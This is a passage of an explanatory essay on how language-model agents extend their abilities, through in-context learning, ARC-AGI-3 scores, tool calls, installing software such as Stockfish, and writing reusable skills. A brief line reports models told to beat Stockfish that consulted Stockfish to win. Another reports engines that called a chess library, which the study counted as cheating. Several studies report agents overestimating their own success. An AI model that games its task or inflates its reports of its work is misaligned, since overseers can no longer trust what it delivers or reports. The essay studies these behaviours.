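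Recognising tasks can also conflict with learning them. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that training data with more extreme and unusual cases helps a model pick the right task from its context, but makes it worse at generalising to new tasks when data is limited. A model can only generalise to new tasks that bear some relation to its training tasks (*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, 2025).

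So in-context learning can do more than select a stored task, but a model's method of learning from context comes from training. When a network fits a function it has never seen, fitting functions was already within its scope, and the examples supplied the data. A task would be stronger evidence of new ability if solving it required combining learned parts in a way that training never did, as the made-up endings require. Even then, a person has noticed what the model lacks and written the examples to remedy it.

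### Chess without an engine

A model's context can leave out much of the skill a task requires. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but reading them does not make anyone a strong player. In games that Kolasani and colleagues ran against an opponent that moved at random, models specially trained in reasoning won 45.4 per cent on average, while the others won 0.7 per cent. Some models followed the instructions but still failed to win. Qwen2.5-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, could keep making legal moves but could not checkmate its opponent. It drew 29 of its 30 games, which lasted almost to the limit of 100 moves a side.

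The best models then played a chess engine at several levels of strength. Kolasani and colleagues estimated ratings from the standard Elo formula, in which a player rated R should score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rᵢ − R)/400))

points per game against an opponent rated Rᵢ, with a draw counting as half a point. They looked for the R at which the expected points matched the points actually scored. OpenAI's o3 at its low setting came out at about 758. A player of that strength should score only about 0.03 points per game against the strongest level that o3 faced, which was rated 1375. The 758 is also well below the 1686 that o3 earned in the 2025 contest between language models. The contest and the benchmark differed in too many ways to say which number is the better guide, but a model's rating evidently depends a good deal on how people test it.

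Writing out more working before each move did improve play without retraining. Reasoning models write this working before they answer, and it becomes part of their context. At its low setting, OpenAI's o4-mini blundered on 11.2 per cent of its moves, where a blunder is a move that cuts the estimated chance of winning by 30 percentage points or more. At the medium setting, which allows more working, it blundered on 4.2 per cent, and the share of moves on which it found the engine's preferred move rose from 10.8 to 19.5 per cent. The extra working helps the model use what it has already learned about chess. It did not produce lasting progress, because the test started a fresh context for every move and gave the model no record of the game so far. The much higher ratings on ChessBenchLLM in late 2026 came from new models.

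### Chollet's measure and the ARC tests

A chess rating measures how well a system plays, not how it came to play that well. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) starts from this distinction. A developer can get almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or providing enough practice, so skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at another. AlphaZero's skill at chess, for example, did not carry over to Go.

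Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. Leaving out some weighting terms, his measure is

intelligence ≈ the average over tasks of (generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system has before it begins that is relevant to the task. Experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when the experience alone does not reveal the solution. Suppose two systems with priors of 0.2 reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.6. If one needed 0.1 units of experience and the other 1.0, they score 2.0 and 0.5. Chollet states all these quantities in terms of the lengths of the shortest programs that could produce a solution. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for calculating scores.

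His test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, with the same unstated rule turning one grid into the other in every pair. The solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The tasks rely only on basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, to put people and machines on a similar footing. Each task also has its own rule, which limits the value of practice. For a language model, this amounts to in-context learning with an unfamiliar rule.

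ARC Prize, which organises ARC, tests the tasks on people and keeps some tasks private so that they stay out of training data. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private tasks of the original version, and every task in the harder second version was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. Models have since caught up, with ARC Prize listing GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on the first version and 95.8 per cent on the second. In both versions, though, the solver is given well-chosen examples and never has to find out what is worth looking at.

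### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the third version, removes that help. The agent plays a series of small games with several levels each. It receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Nobody tells it the rules, what the shapes stand for or how to win. It has to act, see what changes, and work out the rules and the goal.

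The score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with a human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level in no more actions than the baseline. The action count is a proxy for what Chollet calls experience.

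| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for March and July are from Zeng and colleagues, and the September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported the standard scores for November in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The adapted scores for November are from ARC Prize's list of results. ARC Prize does not name the set-up there, but Fable's 97.7 per cent is too high to be its standard score.

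ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the set-ups differ in what remains in the model's context. In the standard one, the model carries forward the notes it selects during a game. In the adapted one, its earlier reasoning stays available too, and software condenses the conversation when it grows too long. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize keeps a standard set-up to compare models fairly, without settings specific to one company.

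These settings can greatly affect scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. Sol scored 13.3 per cent with the official software of the time, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score rose to 38.3 per cent, compared with an estimated 48 per cent for the average human tester. GPT-6 Astra also scored higher with the adapted set-up, reaching at least 96.7 per cent even at the setting for no reasoning, whereas its standard score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed.

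OpenAI's comparison is also good evidence on whether models learn new tasks or recognise them from training. The weights and the games were the same in both conditions, so the extra points came from what the model could retain of its own play, whereas GPT-3 could only work from examples that a person had picked for it. In one game, Astra noted the lengths of several moving parts, the coordinates of the control for each one, and the order in which it planned to use the controls. That game is public, so Astra could in principle have met it in training, but its score of 99.9 per cent in the adapted set-up was on games that are not public. In the same set-up, at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

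But the score counts only actions inside the game, so it covers just part of Chollet's formula. It leaves out the text and practice used to train the model, so a developer who trained a model on many similar games would benefit without any penalty. First-time human players also bring a lifetime of experience, though hardly the same kind. The sceptic Gary Marcus accepts that Astra's result is impressive, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he asks how robust the ability is and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed, predictable rules and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra matches people in general.

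People may also provide much of the method. Zeng and colleagues built software that makes a model write its theory of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. With this software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent in the official set-up. The figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran the weaker games at a higher setting and kept the better score. Still, such a large gain with unchanged weights means that Sol's low score was a poor measure of what it could learn. However, people noticed the problem and redesigned the procedure.

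ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests two of the five steps of self-extension, obtaining knowledge and checking it. ARC Prize chooses the games and starts the agent on each one, so the agent never has to notice that it lacks an ability or decide that a game is worth learning. It also does not have to retain what it learns, because its notes last only as long as the game. If someone started Astra with an empty context on a game it had just completed, it would have to work out the rules again.

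## Finding and installing software for a task the model does badly

Unlike GPT-3, a language model with tool calls can use other programs, such as a calculator, a search engine or a chess engine. If it has a command line, it can also install programs that nobody connected to it beforehand. How far this widens its scope depends on whether it can find and run the right software, and on whether anything prompts it to look.

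### From text to a running program

A model that calls a tool still only produces text. Before the task starts, the scaffold puts a description of each tool into the context, giving its name, what it does and what information it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. For a chess tool, the request might look like this:

```
{"tool": "best_move", "moves_so_far": "e2e4 e7e5", "seconds": 2}
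```

The scaffold recognises the format, starts the engine and passes it the moves. When the engine returns a reply, such as "g1f3", the scaffold adds it to the context and runs the model again. The model, which has no other contact with the engine, can then write another request or its final answer.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write a call as

Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′).

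Here d is the tool, u is the information the model passes to it, and s is the state of the machine before the call. The call produces feedback f, which goes into the context, and a new state s′. The useful result is f when a model gets a move from an engine, and s′ when it installs an engine, because the machine can then do something it could not do before. If a call fails, f is an error message, which the model can use in its next attempt.

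Early research focused on getting single tool calls right. Xu and colleagues count Toolformer (2023) among the systems that taught models to recognise what a request needed and to write the call correctly. People still chose and connected the tools, so these models had a wider scope than GPT-3, but it was still fixed. By the end of that year, *Enhancing Open-Domain Task-Solving Capability of LLMs via Autonomous Tool Integration from GitHub* (2023) had addressed the next problem, which was how to let models bring in tools from GitHub, a public site where programmers share code.

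### A command line in place of a long list

A command line gives a model access to every program on the machine, and to installers that fetch more, through a single tool that runs commands. Connecting every useful program separately would take far more work, and the descriptions alone would fill the model's context. In the UK AI Security Institute's version of *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a widely used test, the agent has just two tools, one that runs commands in bash, the usual Linux command line, and one that runs Python code.

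On many Linux machines, an agent could get a chess move with four lines:

```
sudo apt install stockfish
stockfish
position startpos moves e2e4 e7e5
go depth 20
```

The first line downloads and installs Stockfish, and the second starts it. The third sets up the position after one move by each side, and the fourth starts a search to a depth of 20. The engine prints its analysis and ends with a line giving the best move. The agent didn't need a custom chess tool, but someone had to give it network access and permission to install software.

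*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the name for systems that make most of their progress by running commands and reading the text that comes back. *TerminalWorld* (2026) notes that early tests of this ability covered single skills, such as translating a sentence into a command. The tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 are longer. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), the benchmark has 89 tasks, in which agents compile programs, train models, configure systems and repair broken set-ups. Each task comes with an instruction, an isolated machine, automatic checks and a worked solution that shows the task is possible.

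A model running in a simple loop can do many of these tasks. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 tasks using the test's standard scaffold, which sends the model's keystrokes to a terminal. ChessBenchLLM rated the same model below a program that plays random moves. A model can evidently operate a computer competently and still play chess very badly, and such a model would benefit most from fetching a chess engine. *TerminalWorld* warns that hand-made tasks often differ from what developers do in practice, so the score may not carry over to everyday work.

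### Knowing what it does badly

An agent that could install Stockfish in a minute will not do so if it expects to win without it. Xu and colleagues describe the aim of a tool-using agent as reward minus weighted cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a win is worth 1, installing an engine has a weighted cost of 0.2, and the agent would win 10 per cent of its games alone and 90 per cent with the engine. The engine adds 0.8, so the agent should install it. If the agent wrongly believes it would win 80 per cent of its games alone, the engine seems to add only 0.1, and by the same calculation the agent should skip it.

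The most recent figures on whether models recognise their limits concern factual questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model that cannot answer a question correctly guesses instead of admitting that it does not know. The rate was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

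These rates measure factual recall, not a model's awareness of its own skill. A model may decline to guess the date of a treaty and still overestimate how well it plays chess. It can also know every rule of chess and a great deal about famous games without knowing how well it plays.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave somewhat higher estimates to the tasks they could solve.

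A second experiment attached money to the estimates by offering the model nine tasks in a row, each paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure. A model that succeeds with probability p expects to gain p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, so it should accept whenever p is above one half. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, and accepting only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents an offer.

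The models' decisions largely made sense given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. Experience helped some of them. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose, mainly because it became more cautious. It barely improved at telling the tasks it could do from the ones it couldn't. GPT-4.1 also received feedback on its failures but kept accepting nearly as many offers.

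Longer tasks give an agent more evidence about how well it is doing. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 software repair tasks that took up to about 15 minutes each. A second agent, built on the same model, then inspected each repair and estimated the probability that it worked.

| Model | Repairs that worked | Average estimate |
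|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

A constant error of this kind could easily be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount. The larger problem is that the models gave similar estimates for good and bad repairs. Given one repair that worked and one that did not, GPT-5.2 Codex would rate the working one higher about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Estimates made before the work started did slightly better for all three models, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

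One task involved adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45 per cent chance of success and identified the main risk: the repair needed the exact name of an option, which the agent knew it lacked and could not look up. After the work, an agent that read the finished code put the chance at 82 per cent because the code looked sensible, but the repair failed.

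Instructions can make the estimates more useful. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to search for bugs before giving a number, the overestimates shrank by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction just lowered every estimate by about the same amount. For the other two models, it lowered the estimates for failed repairs more, which suggests they found real faults, but the sample was again too small to be sure.

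The two studies found different changes in confidence during a task. The Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested grew more overconfident as they worked, whereas the average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the later study fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent near the end. The models, tasks and prompts all differed, so there is no obvious way to reconcile the results. The change did not help much in telling successes from failures in either study. All of these models are about a year old or older, and their successors may judge themselves better. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell from one Claude model to the next, but they found no such trend in the GPT or Llama families.

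### Too many calls and too few

Agents are rarely asked to estimate a probability. In ordinary use, they show their judgement by whether they call a tool. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools that 18 models said they would need with the tools they called, using 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required tools, such as a source of live data. Others, such as translation, required none, and a third group combined both kinds. In one condition the model could only name the tools it would need, and in the other it worked freely while the researchers recorded its calls.

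The score for a task is the number of tools in both the correct list and the model's list, divided by the number in at least one of them. A model that calls the one tool it needs and one it does not need scores 0.5. If the task requires no tools, a single call brings the score to zero.

When a task could not be done without tools, every model scored at least 96 per cent at naming them, but scores for calling them ranged from 56 to 97 per cent. On tasks that required no tools, GPT-5 correctly judged that it needed none 94 per cent of the time, but avoided calling any only 59 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched on, avoided calling any only 14 per cent of the time. It still completed 96 per cent of these tasks correctly, so the extra calls wasted time and money but rarely led to a wrong result.

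Unnecessary tool calls can make a model less accurate. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) measured how often models could solve each problem without tools over 1,024 attempts. On problems they solved more than 90 per cent of the time, their accuracy fell when they called tools.

Li and colleagues labelled tasks as needing a tool or not by type, so the label was the same for weak and strong models. This is reasonable for today's weather but not for chess or arithmetic, where whether a model needs a tool depends on how good it is. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead had each of four small models attempt every problem ten times without help. If a model failed even once, they counted it as needing a tool for that problem. They then offered each model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool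 for 817 factual questions.

Between a quarter and a half of the models' decisions were wrong by this standard. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 76 per cent of the arithmetic problems for which it needed one, but also on 45 per cent of those it could solve alone. Llama-3.2-3B did worse than chance, calling it on 25 per cent of the problems for which it needed one and 31 per cent of the others. The standard is strict, since a model that gets nine answers out of ten right still counts as needing help, though it might reasonably skip the calculator. That does not explain why Llama called the calculator more often on the easier problems.

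To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal numbers whether it needed a tool for the problem at hand, and another to predict whether it would call one. On arithmetic, the first classifier worked well for most of the models, so the information about need was present. But in the last stages of processing, this information had almost no connection with the numbers that predicted a call. Most of the wrong decisions arose between registering the need and acting on it. A classifier can sometimes extract information that the network itself never uses, so it may be too strong to say that the models "knew" they needed a tool. Either way, making a model better at recognizing when it needs a tool will not help if its calls do not depend on that information.

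In these experiments, the model is given a list that includes the right tool. An agent that needs a chess engine nobody has installed has to think of it without such a list. The tests do suggest that larger models seldom fail because they call tools too rarely, since they call even tools they don't need.

### ToolMaker turns research code into tools

Scientists often publish the code behind a paper, but other people often struggle to run it because it may depend on particular versions of other programs, large data files or steps missing from the instructions. Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, built ToolMaker, a system running on GPT-4o that turns such code into a tool another agent can call. A person describes the task in one sentence and supplies the web address of the code and a list of inputs with an example of each.

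ToolMaker starts on a clean, isolated machine. It downloads the code, reads the instructions, installs whatever else the code needs and saves a copy of the machine. It then studies the code, makes a plan and writes a short program that performs the task. It runs this program on the example input and judges from the output whether the result is plausible. If it isn't, ToolMaker looks for the cause, rewrites the program, notes what it tried, restores the saved machine and runs the new version.

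Wölflein and colleagues tested ToolMaker on 15 tasks, most of them medical, such as extracting features from images of tissue or outlining structures in scans. They ran each finished tool on inputs that ToolMaker had not seen and applied 124 automatic checks in total. Twelve of the 15 tools passed all of their checks. OpenHands, a general software agent they adapted for comparison, produced three working tools. Seven of its attempts failed because its installation scripts crashed before the tool could run. On average, ToolMaker took about 22 actions and cost 94 cents per tool, compared with about eight actions and 15 cents for OpenHands.

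ToolMaker's hardest success was a tool that trains a model to predict a biological marker from tissue images. The code had to convert the images into features before training. Nobody had told ToolMaker about this step, but it discovered the need for it from failed runs and produced a correct tool after nine rounds of correction and 33 actions.

ToolMaker's failures show the weakness of checking one's own work. After one correction, it accepted its version of a tool that predicts which parts of a protein touch each other, but the tool failed on a protein with a hidden section, which the example input had not included. When the researchers added a hidden section to the example and started again, the tool passed. What counted as working had depended on an example that a person wrote. ToolMaker also accepted a tool for verifying a biological marker after one correction, but that tool then failed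 two of its six checks.

People also chose the task and the code that would solve it, and they included only code they had managed to install and run themselves. ToolMaker therefore gives strong evidence about installing and debugging, the part that stops many human users, but none about whether an agent would notice that it needs software and look for it.

### CASCADE looks for its own instructions

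CASCADE (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not need the web address. It is a group of agents for chemistry and materials science, although its built-in tools and instructions contain nothing specific to either field. One agent searches the web, collects code examples and writes a first solution. A second installs missing packages, which are ready-made collections of code, and runs the solution. If the run fails, three debugging agents work on it at the same time, and they can read the installed packages' source code to find the cause. A final agent picks the best result, preferring an answer that several debuggers reached independently.

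Huang and colleagues wrote 116 tasks with known answers to test CASCADE. Of these, 76 required retrieving, processing, managing or analysing data, and the other 40 required simulations or specialised models. Half of the tasks named the main functions to use or outlined the procedure, while the other half mostly stated the goal. The researchers switched off CASCADE's memory, gave it no help and ran each task three times. They compared it with a version that wrote and ran its code only once, and with one that could search the web and debug in the ordinary way.

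| Model | One attempt | Search and debugging | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.4% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| o3 | 23.1% | 80.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.8% | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6.4% | 5.7% | 19.9% |

With GPT-5, ordinary search and debugging produced almost all of the rise from 35.4 to 93.3 per cent that Huang and colleagues emphasise. CASCADE's extra machinery added less than four points with GPT-5, but much more with weaker models. Claude Code, a commercial programming agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 82.5 per cent of the tasks without that machinery. So by 2025 a good general agent could already find out how to use most of this software.

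Even the version with one attempt could install packages, but it had no way to learn how the software worked or recover from mistakes. Removing the debugging and inspection tools from CASCADE lowered GPT-5's success rate to 62.6 per cent, while removing web search instead lowered it only to 85.4 per cent. GPT-5 seems to have had a rough knowledge of most of these packages and needed feedback on its errors to get the details right. Some smaller models depended more on search, but GPT-4.1 did better without it, since it rarely used the search tools and the instructions for them apparently interfered with its work.

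Some attempts failed because online documentation was out of date and code copied from it did not run. The hard tasks included calculations with ORCA, a quantum chemistry program, and other software that the agent must run through input files and commands. Qwen3-Coder, a small open model, solved none of these tasks with ordinary search and debugging but nearly half with CASCADE. GPT-4.1-nano could not follow the instructions well enough to benefit much from any version. The success rates are slightly too high because they exclude a few runs in which the system broke down, for instance by producing output in the wrong format.

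Many of the tasks with little guidance still named a program, for example by asking for a property to be computed "using xtb", which made choosing the software easier. CASCADE had a more open choice in a demonstration outside the benchmark. Asked whether a crystal would produce a voltage under pressure, it picked a suitable package itself, used it to determine the crystal's symmetry and correctly answered no.

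In another demonstration, CASCADE had to submit an experiment to a robotic laboratory through software the researchers had written for their own use. The software had no documentation and was not online, so it could not have been in the model's training data. CASCADE learned to use it by reading the source code. When a function for balancing the ingredients turned out to be faulty, CASCADE did the calculation itself. It submitted the job after several attempts, and the researchers checked its code before switching on the equipment. CASCADE needed more help to calculate battery voltages. A scientist had to explain how to construct the material without its lithium, and later how to choose a realistic structure with half the lithium removed.

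CASCADE is designed to search the web whenever it treats a problem as complex, and to send a simpler problem through the same process if the first attempt produces an error. It therefore doesn't have to judge its own ability. Errors are easy to detect, so the rule works well for software that crashes when something is wrong, though a legal but bad chess move causes no error.

### Back to the chess engine

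Stockfish is easier to install and run than most of the software in these experiments. It needs no data files from the user, and its instructions fit on a page. If an agent can work out an undocumented laboratory system, it should have little trouble installing and running Stockfish, given a network connection and permission. Most language models would play better chess with it. Kolasani and colleagues tested more than 50 models, and only the strongest could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random.

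Agents have used engines that people had already installed, as GPT-6 Astra did in the test by Phan and colleagues. Fortune (2025) reported that in Palisade Research's 2025 study, some models told to beat Stockfish consulted Stockfish itself to win.

People can do even more of the work for the agent. Programmers have built chess tools that agents can use to read a position from a picture and pass it to a copy of Stockfish on the programmer's machine. Others have written instructions that tell an agent to consult an engine when someone asks for the best move. An agent that follows these instructions may install Stockfish correctly, but the idea of using an engine came from the person who wrote them.

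The voice message that OpenClaw handled is closer to the full example. Nobody had told the agent to look for a transcription service, but the gap was obvious, as it is after a crash, because the agent could not read an audio file as text. In chess, the agent would have to suspect that its own moves were bad, and the studies of self-assessment suggest that 2025 models were poor at this.

An agent that copies a chess engine's moves wins games without becoming a better player, but it could also use the engine to find what it had failed to notice. Epoch AI made its chess puzzles by having weakened copies of Stockfish play games, then using the full-strength engine to find positions where the player had missed the single best move. An agent could examine its own games in the same way, by choosing each move without help and then counting how often the engine rated another move higher. This would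 measure its play without relying on its own opinion. However, the agent would have to install the engine before it had this evidence that it needed one.

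## Writing new tools and keeping them for later

When no existing program can do a task, an agent can write its own. If the agent stores what it wrote as a skill, it can reuse the program in later tasks.

### From a missing tool to a stored one

Systems that collect skills differ in their details, but most follow roughly this procedure:

```
read the short description of every stored skill
if a description fits the task:
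    load that skill
else:
    write new code or instructions
    test and revise until they pass or the budget runs out
    if they pass:
        store them with a short description
do the task
```

In a common format from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, each skill is a folder that contains a text file of instructions, and sometimes programs as well. The file begins with a name and a one-line description. The scaffold puts only the name and description into the context, and the agent reads the rest when it picks the skill. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted about two million such skills, nearly all in public collections.

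Suppose a coding agent has to win chess games on a machine with no network connection. None of its stored tool descriptions mentions chess, so it writes an engine. To test whether the engine follows the rules, the agent uses it to count the legal sequences of one, two, three and four moves from the opening position, then compares the totals with the known values of 20, 400, 8,902 and 197,281. When the totals match, the agent saves the engine with the description "finds a good chess move in a given position" and the command that starts it. A week later, in a new session with an empty context, the agent reads the description and runs the engine.

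The library is only as reliable as the tests used to check its tools. An engine that lacks the en passant rule, a special pawn capture, would still get all four totals right, because that capture cannot happen before the fifth move of a game, counting each side's moves separately. An agent that stopped testing at four moves would store a faulty engine labeled as working.

### Chess engines written by agents

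In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026), two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, wrote 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages. Acher prompted the agents but gave them no chess knowledge or guidance on how to build an engine. The agents produced at least one working engine in every language, even Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands. For several languages, the researchers found no earlier public engine of similar scope, so the agents are unlikely to have copied one in those cases.

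The strongest engines, all written in fast mainstream languages, reached 1900 to 2100 Elo. A first working engine in a mainstream language typically took a handful of prompts and cost $2 to $30. Engines in the harder languages took 25 to 50 prompts and cost $60 to $480. Based on the ChessBenchLLM ratings, which use a different scale, an agent built on GPT-5.5 would probably gain more than a thousand points by writing an engine, while one built on the best language model might gain nothing.

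A project may get much further when a person stays involved. In *Sable 1.6*, Dylan (2026) presented an engine on a chess programming forum and said that Claude had written the code "under my direction". The thread's title gives the engine's strength as about 3200 on the scale of CCRL, a rating list for chess engines. The two projects may have differed in models, time and rating scale, so the gap of more than a thousand points does not measure how much the direction helped.

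The agents in Acher and Jézéquel's study tested their engines without being told to. They checked the rules by counting moves, and they estimated playing strength from games. Their checks of the rules were sound in principle, because exact answers exist, but their estimates of strength were 200 to 1,100 points too high. At the worst error, 1,078 points, an engine that expected an even match would score

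1 / (1 + 10^(1078/400)) = 0.002

points per game, or about one point in 500 games. The agents had played too few games, at speeds too fast for the engines to search properly. They also used these estimates to judge whether a change had helped and when to stop, so they tended to stop too early.

A few engines called an existing chess library instead of working out the moves themselves. Acher and Jézéquel counted this as cheating, because the agents were supposed to write the engine. For a user who only wanted to win, it would have been a sensible shortcut.

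### Agents that build a library

In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of a growing skill library to Voyager (2023), an agent that plays *Minecraft*. A language model wrote each of Voyager's skills as a program, revised it based on what happened in the game, and checked for itself whether the skill worked. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, also from 2023, a strong model wrote tools that a cheaper model then used. Alita (2025) applied tool-making to the varied requests people give a general assistant. It started with few built-in tools and made others as tasks required them.

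MUSE-Autoskill, from ByteDance, does more to maintain its stored skills. The agent writes a new skill when no stored one is sufficient. If the skill comes with tests, it must pass them before it enters the library. Otherwise, the system relies on weaker evidence, such as whether the skill runs without errors. The agent keeps a file of notes on each stored skill and adds what it learns from using it. It can also merge overlapping skills and remove those that keep failing.

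Only 8 per cent of the 50 skills that Lin and colleagues examined included tests. The agent had written 90 per cent of the skills as instructions in a single text file, so the library is more like a set of working notes than a collection of tested programs.

Other systems write tools while revising the agent as a whole. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a second agent that studies the first one's successes and failures.

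### Skills written by agents and by people

Li and colleagues tested whether skills help on 87 tasks, such as assessing flood risk and scheduling work in a factory. They ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold, with three attempts per task, and checked the results automatically. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. On the flood task, agents without a skill improvised their statistics and succeeded 1.9 per cent of the time. With a human-written skill that described the standard method and how to run it, they succeeded 68.5 per cent of the time.

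For three of the combinations, the researchers also tested skills that the agents had written. An agent first read the task, inspected the files and wrote skills for the task, with an instruction not to solve it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with those skills in a separate session.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
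| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents performed worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. A few runs are missing, but counting them all as successes would raise the scores by only one to three percentage points. In an earlier version of the experiment, agents wrote a procedure before solving each task, and their success rate fell by 1.3 points on average. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, found the earlier results useful but called for replication on other benchmarks.

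Records of individual runs suggest that the arrangement caused part of the drop. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the second agent never opened the skills, so their content cannot have affected the result. With Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial. On a task to convert a 3D model, the first agent produced a correct file while writing its skill and left the file in a temporary folder, as instructed. It used up the trial before the second agent could deliver anything.

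Other skills were wrong. One gave millimetres as the unit for measurements in a 3D scan, and an agent that used it reported a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. This example is fairly weak evidence of a faulty skill, because the researchers later changed the check to accept millimetres as well. The clearest success is also weak evidence, because that skill listed the exact faults in the program the agent had to repair and would not have helped with another program.

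The test also favoured the human-written skills. Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality and accepted only tasks that became much easier with skills. The 16.6-point gain therefore applies to good instructions on tasks that need them, and may not hold for an average skill from a public collection.

Lin and colleagues changed the order of work by having their agents attempt each task first and write a skill only when the attempt had gone well enough to learn from. They tested the agents on 75 of the SkillsBench tasks with five runs each, and every agent ran on GPT-5.5.

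| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 44.8% | 47.5% | 57.6% |
| Claude Code | 42.4% | 44.3% | 56.2% |
| MUSE-Autoskill | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |

Self-written skills now helped every agent, though less than human-written ones. MUSE-Autoskill had written skills for only 47 of the tasks, and the other 28 counted as zero. On the 47, it scored 74.9 per cent with no skills, 81.2 per cent with human-written skills and 85.2 per cent with its own. Lin and colleagues tested each skill on the task it came from, and some skills contained file names or number ranges from the original run. A human author who had just solved the same task could have included such details too, so the result may not show that agents surpass human authors, as Lin and colleagues claim.

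The 28 tasks without a self-written skill say more about scope. Since 47 × 74.9 / 75 = 46.9, the agent's score on the 47 tasks accounts for practically all of its 47.0 per cent without skills. It must have scored close to zero on the other 28. With human-written skills, its score on those 28 was

(75 × 59.7 − 47 × 81.2) / 28 ≈ 24 per cent.

The same calculation gives about a quarter for Codex and Claude Code. The agents' own skills made them more reliable at tasks they could already do some of the time, while human-written skills let them do tasks that had been outside their scope. The method makes this difference almost inevitable, since an agent that never succeeds at a task has no successful attempt to write up. Lin and colleagues suggest learning from failed attempts as well.

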